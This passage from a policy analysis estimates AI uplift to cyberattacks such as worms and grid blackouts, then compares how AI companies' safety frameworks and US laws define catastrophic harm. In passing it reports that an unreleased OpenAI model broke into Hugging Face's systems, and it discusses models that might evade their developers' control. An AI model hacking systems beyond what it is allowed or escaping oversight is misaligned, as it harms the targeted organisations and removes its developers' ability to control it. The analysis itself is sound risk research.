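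Halstead and Righetti think these people lack an "elite exploit", which is code that uses flaws in software on more than 10 million computers to take control of them remotely, without the victims clicking on anything. They think getting one is much harder than the rest of the work. Their main evidence is the 2017 leak, since both attacks followed within two months of the tools becoming public.

The model divides possible attackers into five classes, from about a million hobbyists to the five or so most capable states. For each class i, it multiplies two probabilities:

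pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

Capability is the chance that members of the class could launch a damaging worm within a year if they wanted to. Willingness is the chance that at least one of them would want to. The expected damage from the first major worm of the year is then

(1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)) × D

where D is the damage from one attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the five probabilities are 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 5%. The chance of at least one attack is 12.4%, and if D is $10 billion, the expected damage is $1.24 billion a year. The model stops at the first attack because that attack could change the risk of later ones, by inspiring imitators or by prompting companies to improve their security.

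For the AI scenario, Halstead and Righetti imagine a study in which access to AI lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. They assume the AI system has open weights and no safeguards. There may be 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled hackers, so at least 2,500 would gain this ability. In the model, this raises expected damage from the first worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

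The estimate could be too low because the model treats everyone in a class as equally capable. If capability is 25% and someone in the class is certainly willing, the chance of an attack is 25%. But if ten willing hackers each have an independent 25% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, the model should probably have had a separate term for the number of attackers. The estimate also covers only economic damage.

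### What experts and forecasters expected

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters responded in July and August 2025, and four experts and 13 superforecasters responded to a second wave in December and January. Participants read a shortened draft of the report without its probability estimates, so their answers are a better check than those of the bioterrorism reviewers, who saw Righetti's numbers. But the group was very small, and the researchers chose experts who were easy to reach.

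The table gives the median answers for 2026. I calculated the two starting probabilities from the reported increases.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, without further AI progress | about 12% | 5% |
| The same, if AI gives the uplift described above | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms, without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
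| The same, with the uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The first two rows fit the risk model fairly well. At $10 billion or more per attack, an extra 29 percentage points of probability adds at least $2.9 billion a year, and an extra 10 points adds at least $1 billion. The last two rows suggest a much larger increase, $52 billion for the experts and $23 billion for the superforecasters. If the experts' totals were right, worms alone would add nearly as much expected harm as the $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues estimated for all AI-assisted cybercrime.

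Halstead and Righetti find the starting totals implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. Forecasts of extreme outcomes probably explain some of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in 2026, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to expected damage. But Halstead and Righetti's own analysis suggests that losses above $200 billion are unlikely. I trust the smaller estimate more, though only as a rough indication of scale.

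All of these answers predate Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert thought AI would reach the 25% condition in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029. According to POWER magazine's *Project Glasswing*, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser by April 2026. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative. They don't think AI has met the condition, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of the same ability would meet it. The forecasts of when AI will meet the condition are more outdated than the estimates of the damage if it does.

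Project Glasswing, a coalition of 12 large technology companies, uses Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that a new fix takes between two weeks and three months to reach 90% of users of common software. They therefore expect releasing a more capable model to raise the risk during that period. After six to twelve months, software that developers checked with AI would start to replace older versions, and the net effect could be to raise or lower the risk.

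### The power grid

A worm needs one very good tool, but a catastrophic attack on the power grid needs many people with different skills. In GovAI's July 2026 report *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. Measured by people affected times days without power, that is about 10,000 times more disruption than the largest cyberattack on a grid so far, which was comparable to 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

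Van der Merwe examines two routes to such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or start a cascade of failures and stop operators from restoring power. The main constraint on both is operational capacity, the ability to coordinate many kinds of expertise in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than a single technical bottleneck like the elite exploit. An AI system that let low-skilled people do this would probably pose worse dangers in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation restrains them outside active conflict. Van der Merwe therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly precautions aimed specifically at it, and thinks attacks causing $10 billion in damage, which appear qualitatively easier, may be a more useful trigger.

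Murray and colleagues model a smaller attack of this kind. In their scenario, a state prepares to cut power to about 1 million American customers during a future crisis. It wants to cause billions of dollars of damage without making retaliation certain. Recent events are consistent with this restraint. According to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, China has gained access to American energy systems without causing outages. The United States reportedly switched power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026, but it did so during the military operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, against a country with little ability to retaliate.

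The constraint on operational capacity could loosen if AI systems did more of the work. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes an emerging trend of AI agents carrying out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI removes the shortage of skilled labour that limits financially motivated attackers. That argument concerns large numbers of cheap attempts, where failures hardly matter. An attack on hundreds of parts of a grid has to succeed at many of them at about the same time, so a low success rate would be a serious obstacle.

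*Business Blackout*, a 2015 scenario by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, gives a much higher cost for a blackout. In it, hackers cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, for about four days. The outage costs $243 billion, as Fortune (2015) reported, and a more severe version costs $1 trillion. The first version costs about $650 per person per day, compared with about $140 in the GovAI estimate. At the higher rate, an outage affecting the same 93 million people would cause a $100 billion loss in less than two days. The two estimates probably differ partly in what they include, since the *Business Blackout* figure covers indirect losses.

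The scenario's likelihood is as uncertain as its cost. Fortune puts it at 1 in 200 a year, which would mean an expected loss of $1.2 billion a year, close to the historical average for worms. But insurers commonly use a 1-in-200-year loss to test their finances, so the number may be a planning convention. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, is sceptical of such scenarios and compares them with the blackouts that hurricanes cause. Johansmeyer accepts that people fear a cyberattack would black out the country and set off riots, but suggests the risk may not be real.

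### How separate losses become one event

A cyberattack could harm thousands of organisations at once without cutting the power, because many of them use the same software. In 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, cancelled hospital operations and stopped bank payments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the damage at more than $5 billion. This was an accident, but an attacker who controlled a similar update could have reached the same computers and destroyed their data.

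Companies also share suppliers. NotPetya reached the shipping company Maersk through M.E.Doc, a local program on one computer in its Ukrainian operation. In the study by Crosignani and colleagues, companies that traded with the eight infected firms lost about four times as much as those firms, even though the worm may never have touched them.

Code that spreads by itself turns one successful attack into many, as contagion does in an epidemic. At WannaCry's doubling rate, such code would spread from one computer to 10,000 in about 16 hours. Few organisations could install a fix in that time, even if one existed.

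Finally, victims compete for the same help. If 10,000 companies are attacked at random times over a year, about 27 need help each day. If one flaw hits all of them on the same morning, most will have to wait, and their losses will grow each day. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* finds that the US government already needs to improve its coordination and leadership in smaller incidents, and that the centre meant to coordinate the response would have to expand to handle a large one. The compound model assumes that the size of each loss doesn't depend on the number of losses, but when responders are overloaded, each victim loses more because there are so many others.

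AI could create another common cause. If many criminals use the same AI system, they may find the same flaw at about the same time.

### The same average with a different worst year

Suppose each of 10,000 companies has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, about 100 companies lose $1 million each, for a total close to $100 million. Now suppose instead that all the losses would come from one flaw in shared software, which attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting that year. Each company's risk and the expected total are the same, but on average nobody loses anything in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year the companies lose $10 billion.

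The middle column of the next table adds a mixed case, in which a shared flaw accounts for one tenth of each company's risk.

| | Independent losses | One tenth of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | $10 million | $313 million | $995 million |
| Chance of a $10 billion year | practically zero | 0.1% | 1% |
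| Loss exceeded about once in 200 years | $127 million | $116 million | $10 billion |

If a tenth of the risk comes from a shared flaw, the standard deviation of losses is about 30 times larger. But the 1-in-200-year loss falls slightly, because the shared flaw causes losses only once in 1,000 years and the ordinary losses are a little less common. An insurer that tested itself only against a 1-in-200-year loss would conclude that the mixed portfolio was safer.

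Insurers therefore also build scenarios, but their loss estimates can differ greatly. Allianz (2026) cites a Lloyd's scenario in which a major cyberattack exposes the global economy to losses of $3.5 trillion, about 18 times the loss in the worst version of Bashe. Like the largest RAND totals, this figure leaves out the probability of the event. If that probability were 1 in 1,000 a year, the scenario would add $3.5 billion to expected yearly harm. At 1 in 100, it would add $35 billion.

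There is some evidence that the worst losses are growing. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the International Monetary Fund found that the most extreme cyber losses were about four times as large in 2024 as in 2017. Insurance claims would show only part of such a trend, because insurers cover only part of the cost. A source cited by Allianz estimates that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest American companies by revenue $5.4 billion, and that insurance covered 10% to 20% of that.

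## Which kind of harm do AI companies' thresholds measure?

Cyberattacks can cause both kinds of harm, so a company that wants to limit the danger from its models must decide which kind it will act on. Companies record such decisions in safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Those from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic differ enough to lead to opposite conclusions about the same risk.

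### Severity thresholds and capability thresholds

A severity threshold is an amount of harm, such as 1,000 deaths, above which a company treats an outcome as severe or catastrophic. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known pathogen, at which the company strengthens its safeguards. The company uses a threat model to work out which abilities would make an outcome above the severity threshold noticeably more likely, and sets the capability threshold at that level.

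Testers can check a model's abilities before release, but they can't count the deaths it might later cause. In practice, capability thresholds therefore trigger safeguards, while severity thresholds determine which abilities the company looks for. If a company's severity threshold counts only single incidents, the company has little reason to test for abilities that would lead to a million more small frauds. A capability threshold can still happen to cover aggregate harm when the same ability could contribute to both kinds of harm. For example, an AI system that finds software flaws on its own could help someone build one enormous worm or help thousands of criminals with ordinary break-ins.

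Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments let each company express its thresholds as model capabilities, as estimates of risk or in other ways. They do not define "severe" or specify whether the harm has to come from one event, so each company has had to decide both for itself.

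### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition does not limit this harm to a single incident or a period of time, so a reader could apply it to one attack, a year of attacks, or all the harm a model ever contributes to.

OpenAI gives five criteria for a "tracked category", a type of ability that it tests for and prepares safeguards against:

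1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path by which the ability could lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model reaches the severity threshold.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using the tools that existed around 2021.
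5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or no feasible remedy could prevent it.

AI-assisted fraud clearly meets the first criterion, and it could meet the third if yearly totals count. Fraud is old, but the fourth criterion's wording on scale and cost could cover an old crime that has become much cheaper to commit. The fifth criterion is the hardest to meet. Each victim's loss is immediate, but the total takes months to build up, which gives banks, the police and OpenAI time to respond. On the most natural reading, aggregate harm therefore fails the fifth criterion, although OpenAI does not discuss the case.

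OpenAI nevertheless includes cybersecurity among its three tracked categories, alongside biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. Each category has a High threshold, for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that could open an unprecedented route. OpenAI considers a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI associates this level with the risk of a greater volume of existing cyberattacks, which might upset the balance between attackers and defenders. In the compound model, this is a rise in the frequency of attacks, not necessarily in their size.

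The Critical cyber level is closer to a single-event model. An AI model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The associated risk is that one actor causes a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. Both biological levels also concern events that are each severe. At High, a model helps novices make known biological or chemical threats, which OpenAI expects to make terrorist attacks more frequent. At Critical, a model could help an expert create a new threat that causes millions of deaths.

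So the High cyber level describes aggregate harm, but the definition of severe harm and the fifth criterion seem to describe single events. By published estimates, only the most pessimistic scenarios for a single event would meet that definition on cost alone. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the $243 billion blackout from Lloyd's and Cambridge would qualify, but the $100 billion blackout in GovAI's report on the power grid would not. Neither would Halstead and Righetti's rough upper limit for a worm today, $150 billion, or NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion.

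Yearly totals reach that level more easily. Cybercrime would have to rise by 40% on the $500 billion baseline to add $200 billion in one year. The $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues attribute to public access to one very capable model is about a third of that, so it would pass $200 billion within three years if OpenAI added the years together. The aggregate reading therefore makes a severe cyber outcome easier to find, but the fifth criterion seems to rule that reading out. A single cyberattack could also qualify by killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, for example by disabling hospitals, but the dollar estimates leave out this kind of harm.

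### OpenAI's second definition

In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal obligations in California and the European Union. It defines systemic risk as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". This threshold explicitly applies to a single incident, and its dollar figure is at least 200 times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework. NotPetya would have exceeded it, and WannaCry probably would have too.

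The word "including" allows OpenAI to treat other severe harms as systemic, so the single-incident clause does not strictly exclude aggregate harm. But that clause has the only numbers in the definition. The cyber tiers that follow are nearly the same as in the older framework. Tier 2 covers models that help small organisations by removing bottlenecks to scaling, and one example is the ability to "scale the volume of existing cyberattacks". Tier 3 repeats the Critical level. OpenAI has thus attached almost the same capability thresholds to two very different amounts of harm, which suggests that its severity thresholds have little influence on where it sets the capability thresholds.

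OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it reflects the company's own practices. OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks when it announced its new document for regulators. A million extra frauds might therefore count under the company's own definition if OpenAI adds them up, but they would fall outside the numerical test in the document for regulators.

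The Preparedness Framework is also due to change. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment and was keeping its largest planned training run of that kind on hold.

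OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten framework by mid-November 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September) still applied the Preparedness Framework when it named Astra the first model to meet the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes new safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough), a review at each stage of development and stricter isolation of models during training. These changes mostly concern what OpenAI's own models might do if they escape control, and they don't specify whether severe harm includes harm added up over a year.

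The Astra pause also shows that a company can act on a capability threshold without knowing much about harm. OpenAI had to judge what the model could do, but it did not have to estimate how many attacks Astra would add or how much damage they would do.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, set the cyber threshold at the point where a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". It used the same phrase for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Additional" refers to uplift over a baseline, and "expected" means that probabilities matter, so the phrase describes a measure similar to those that Righetti and Anterola et al. calculate.

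It is less clear what "at severe scale" applies to. It could describe the total additional expected harm, in which case 16 million extra phishing attempts could count together, or the scale of each event, in which case the threshold would cover only the added chance of individually severe attacks. The mention of high-impact attacks favours the second reading for cyber. Google DeepMind gave no number for "severe", so outsiders can't check whether an estimate such as $67.9 billion would meet the threshold under either reading.

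Meta was the most explicit about aggregate harm. Its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, named as one catastrophic outcome widespread economic damage to individuals or companies from large-scale fraud and scams in which criminals build a victim's trust over a long conversation. No single scam causes widespread economic damage, so this outcome can only be the total from many scams. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its own five criteria, but fraud is not among OpenAI's tracked categories.

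Meta's list probably offered less protection than it seems to. Its thresholds depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, but criminals already use large numbers of forced workers, without AI, to run the kind of scams the list covers. A model that made these scams 20% more profitable would add a great deal of harm without uniquely enabling them.

Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The wording from Google DeepMind and Meta is from 2025 and may have changed since.

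### Anthropic's policy

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It gives no number of deaths or dollars and says it deliberately avoids any statutory definition.

Two of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern misuse for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model crosses the higher one if it could replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of perhaps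 a few hundred leading specialists. The new weapons Anthropic has in mind could have consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

Both thresholds are about single events. At the lower one, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This standard concerns the probability of a catastrophe and doesn't count the yearly total of smaller harms. It is similar to Righetti's question of how much AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic, although Anthropic doesn't specify how large an increase would be significant.

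Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, points out that cyber operations were never a formal category. Earlier versions mentioned them only as an ability under "active assessment". Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, removed the mention, and Anthropic did not explain why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now think these risks are unlikely to result in catastrophic harm. That view would be consistent with the worm estimates in the previous section if "catastrophic" means something on the scale of COVID-19.

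Anthropic does address cyberattacks outside its voluntary policy. It says that its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it maintains for legal purposes, covers how it assesses cyber offence along with other risks and sorts models into tiers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also names cyber as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk that new rules for the largest developers should address. So Anthropic asks lawmakers to regulate a risk for which its own voluntary policy sets no threshold. It would presumably defend this by pointing to the division of labour it describes in the voluntary policy, in which it leaves other harms to its rules for users and its research on social effects, and handles legal requirements in separate documents.

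### The frameworks compared

The last column of the table is a classification of the wording, and the companies do not use these labels themselves.

| Framework | Harm floor | Unit counted | Kind of harm captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated | Unclear: the criteria favour single events, but the High cyber level describes aggregate harm |
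| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | A single incident | Single-event, though the definition is open-ended |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | "Severe scale", with no number | Additional expected harm | Unclear: could include both |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No number; COVID-19 as the comparison for new weapons | The chance of a catastrophe | Single-event |
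| Meta (February 2025) | Named outcomes, with no number | Varies by outcome | Both, including fraud at scale |

The harm floors are hard to compare because only two of the five have numbers. Companies also measure uplift from different baselines. For its High biological level, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, while for new weapons Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date prevents a company from arguing that a dangerous model adds nothing because its rivals already sell one. But as the years pass, the measured uplift increasingly includes help that attackers could get elsewhere.

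### Risk A and Risk B under two definitions

The first section compared two risks with the same expected loss of $10 billion a year. Risk A was a million frauds of $10,000 each, and Risk B was a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion event. Suppose an AI model increases both by the same proportion, making the frauds more numerous and the event more likely. One company uses the single-incident definition from OpenAI's governance framework. Another reads Google DeepMind's phrase broadly and sets its own floor at $1 billion of added expected harm a year, because Google DeepMind gives no number.

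| Increase due to AI | Added expected harm from each risk | Counts under the single-incident definition | Counts under the expected-harm definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million a year | Risk B only | Neither |
| Doubling | $10 billion a year | Risk B only | Both |
| Tenfold | $90 billion a year | Risk B only | Both |

Under the single-incident definition, Risk A never counts, no matter how many frauds AI adds. Risk B passes the $1 billion test even if AI adds very little to it. The company decides whether an extra chance of 1 in 100,000 is a "material" risk, and OpenAI gives no probability at which a risk becomes material.

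The expected-harm definition has the advantage of treating the two risks the same way, but a company that uses it needs to know the probability of Risk B, which can't be estimated from the historical record. If that probability were 1 in 100,000 before AI, doubling it would add only $100 million a year in expected harm, and Risk B would fall below the threshold. The single-incident definition avoids much of this difficulty because a company only has to show that the event is possible, that its model would contribute materially, and that the damage would be large.

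### The case for concentrating on severe, new and irreversible harms

OpenAI defends its high bar by arguing that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Anthropic similarly wants to limit its policy to the main measures against its highest-priority risks. Because staff time is limited, a company that had to apply its strictest process to every kind of crime would probably apply it less carefully to biological weapons.

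A low aggregate threshold, such as $1 billion a year, would also be hard to use. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would exceed it on its own. Many useful models might do the same, since a model that writes good emails and good code helps criminals too. If nearly every new model crossed the threshold, companies could no longer use it to tell dangerous models from ordinary ones. Companies might also become reluctant to admit that they had crossed it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old thresholds triggered such burdensome measures that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed them.

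Another argument is that society already has ways of dealing with fraud. It is a crime everywhere, banks can block and sometimes refund payments, and companies buy security software and insurance. If a model turned out to help fraudsters more than expected, its developer could tighten the safeguards or suspend accounts before most of the harm occurred. Those steps would not stop an epidemic that had already started. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's fifth criterion, and it suggests that aggregate harm calls for monitoring after release more than for a threshold before it. OpenAI takes this view of harmful manipulation, including influence operations, and considers monitoring of deployed systems a better response to many of these risks than testing a model in advance.

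The argument is weaker for open-weight models because a developer can't withdraw them after release. If such a model adds a small amount of fraud every year, that harm is as irreversible as any on OpenAI's list.

### The case against

A 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion in expected harm, about the same as GovAI's headline figure for AI-assisted epidemics, but only the epidemics count under every definition in the table. The extra cybercrime could occur without any single incident causing more than $1 billion in harm. It would be too small to meet OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" unless the company added up several years, and it would not count toward Anthropic's thresholds.

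Whether society notices and responds in time also depends on the size of the increase. A 2% rise in cybercrime, worth $10 billion a year, would be too small to show up in the statistics. A company that waits for evidence of such an increase after release may wait indefinitely, which is a good reason to assess the model's abilities beforehand. Ordinary law punishes the fraudster, but fraudsters are often in another country and most victims never report the crime.

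Companies also test one model at a time, while the harm adds up across all models. If five companies each released a model that raised cybercrime by 4%, each model would add $20 billion a year, for a total of $100 billion, but none would reach a threshold of $100 billion per model. Anthropic accepts a version of this point for catastrophic risk. It rewrote its policy partly because the overall level of risk depends on what every developer does, and its periodic risk reports now cover all of its public models together. However, the misuse threats that the policy requires these reports to address are chemical and biological.

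Persuasion is the clearest example of a category that fell outside the criteria. Version 1 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked it, with a Critical level for content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests. Version 2 dropped it, and *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that many aspects of the problem need a response from society, but thought that OpenAI should still prepare for it. He had also put the argument to OpenAI's o3 model and got back a recommendation to restore persuasion as at least a research category, which covers abilities that OpenAI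 studies but does not yet track.

Omitting persuasion matters for fraud because fraud depends on persuasion. In the model by Anterola and colleagues, phishing and business email fraud account for about half of the added harm, although the inputs are mostly guesses. OpenAI's governance framework does include harmful manipulation, but it describes its approach as exploratory and doesn't define tiers for manipulation as it does for cyber offence.

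OpenAI's threshold for hacking can cover harm that accumulates from many small attacks, so the claim that aggregate harm escapes every trigger goes too far. A model that could automate break-ins against reasonably protected companies would reach OpenAI's High level, and OpenAI would have to add safeguards against misuse before releasing it, even if each break-in cost the victim only $20,000. The safeguards depend on what the model can do, not on how OpenAI adds up the harm. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about OpenAI's thresholds, especially for cyber, and terms such as "reasonably hardened" do leave the company plenty of discretion. A model far below the High level may still greatly help a fraudster who needs only a convincing voice and patient correspondence.

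## What do laws count as a single incident?

OpenAI's single-incident definition closely follows the one in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. SB 53 doesn't make developers pay for harm their models cause, so the definition mainly determines which dangers they have to look for and report.

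### California's wording

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

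1. Giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
3. Evading the control of its developer or user.

This list includes helping a person make a biological weapon but not helping a person hack. Suppose a state's hackers used a model to write a worm like NotPetya, and it caused $10 billion of damage. The attack would be a single incident with ten times the threshold damage, but it would probably fall outside the definition because humans planned and released the worm, and a worm is not one of the listed weapons. SB 53's findings name "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a danger, but the definition covers only hacking that a model does more or less alone.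 It therefore excludes most AI-assisted cybercrime, however incidents are counted.

The list includes fraud, as "theft by false pretense". Suppose an AI agent ran a scam without supervision and took $6,000 from each of 200,000 people, or $1.2 billion in total. The scam would meet the threshold if the whole operation is one incident, but would fall far below it if each victim is a separate incident. Single thefts can exceed $1 billion. In February 2025, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The theft wording would therefore have some use even if each victim were a separate incident, which weakens the argument that legislators must have meant to include whole operations because hardly any single fraud costs $1 billion.

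The drafting history also favours the narrow reading. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version of SB 53 that set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries and counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A scam against 200,000 people is plainly a scheme. Before the bill passed, legislators halved the casualty threshold, which broadened the law, but they also removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which narrowed the range of harms that can be counted together. Courts often draw conclusions from such deletions, although the legislators may have thought the words redundant.

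SB 53 does not require regular review of the clause. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

### SB 1047, New York and Illinois

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have counted the damage from a series of attacks together. Its definition of critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". If hackers attacked 50 water companies and did $12 million of damage to each, the $600 million total would have qualified. SB 1047 also covered models that gave precise instructions for such attacks, so it would have applied even if humans carried them out. Both differences made its cyber provision broader than SB 53's, but it would still have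 left out ordinary crime against households and small firms.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was, so the veto is weak evidence about whether adding up the harm from a series of attacks is workable.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's model. It did not require the harm to come from one incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments largely replaced its definitions with California's. The law takes effect in January 2027. As in California, the casualty threshold fell and the rule for counting harm became stricter.

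Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a guide to a bill in Congress, lists SB 315 with the California and New York laws among several "closely related" statutes. SB 315 therefore probably uses a similar definition, but the history of the other two laws shows that related texts can differ on this point.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same amounts and the same phrase, "arising from a single incident", as SB 53, but differs in two details that affect cybercrime. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, provided that the model's help is "not publicly available", so the imagined successor to NotPetya could count. It also does not count lost equity value as property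 damage, so a company whose shares lost $2 billion in value after a breach could not add that sum to its losses.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk includes the single-incident clause, so the Secretary could not use this power against a model that increased fraud by $50 billion a year through millions of small crimes.

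The bill would also require the largest developers to hire an independent organisation to check whether their precautions are adequate. It defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Developers could count the benefits to all users, but only the harms that pass the single-incident test. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to its users, adds $30 billion a year in losses from small frauds and creates $1 billion a year of expected catastrophic harm. Its benefits exceed its catastrophic risk by $19 billion a year, but society is $11 billion a year worse off. An evaluator could avoid this result by subtracting the fraud losses from the benefits first, which the definition neither requires nor forbids.

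The bill's reporting requirement would be broader than its power to suspend. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident, including a loss of control over a model, require no harm. Under SB 53, by contrast, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The commentary summarises the bill as letting the government see a lot but "still only act on large events".

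### The AEGIS Act and the dispute over its threshold

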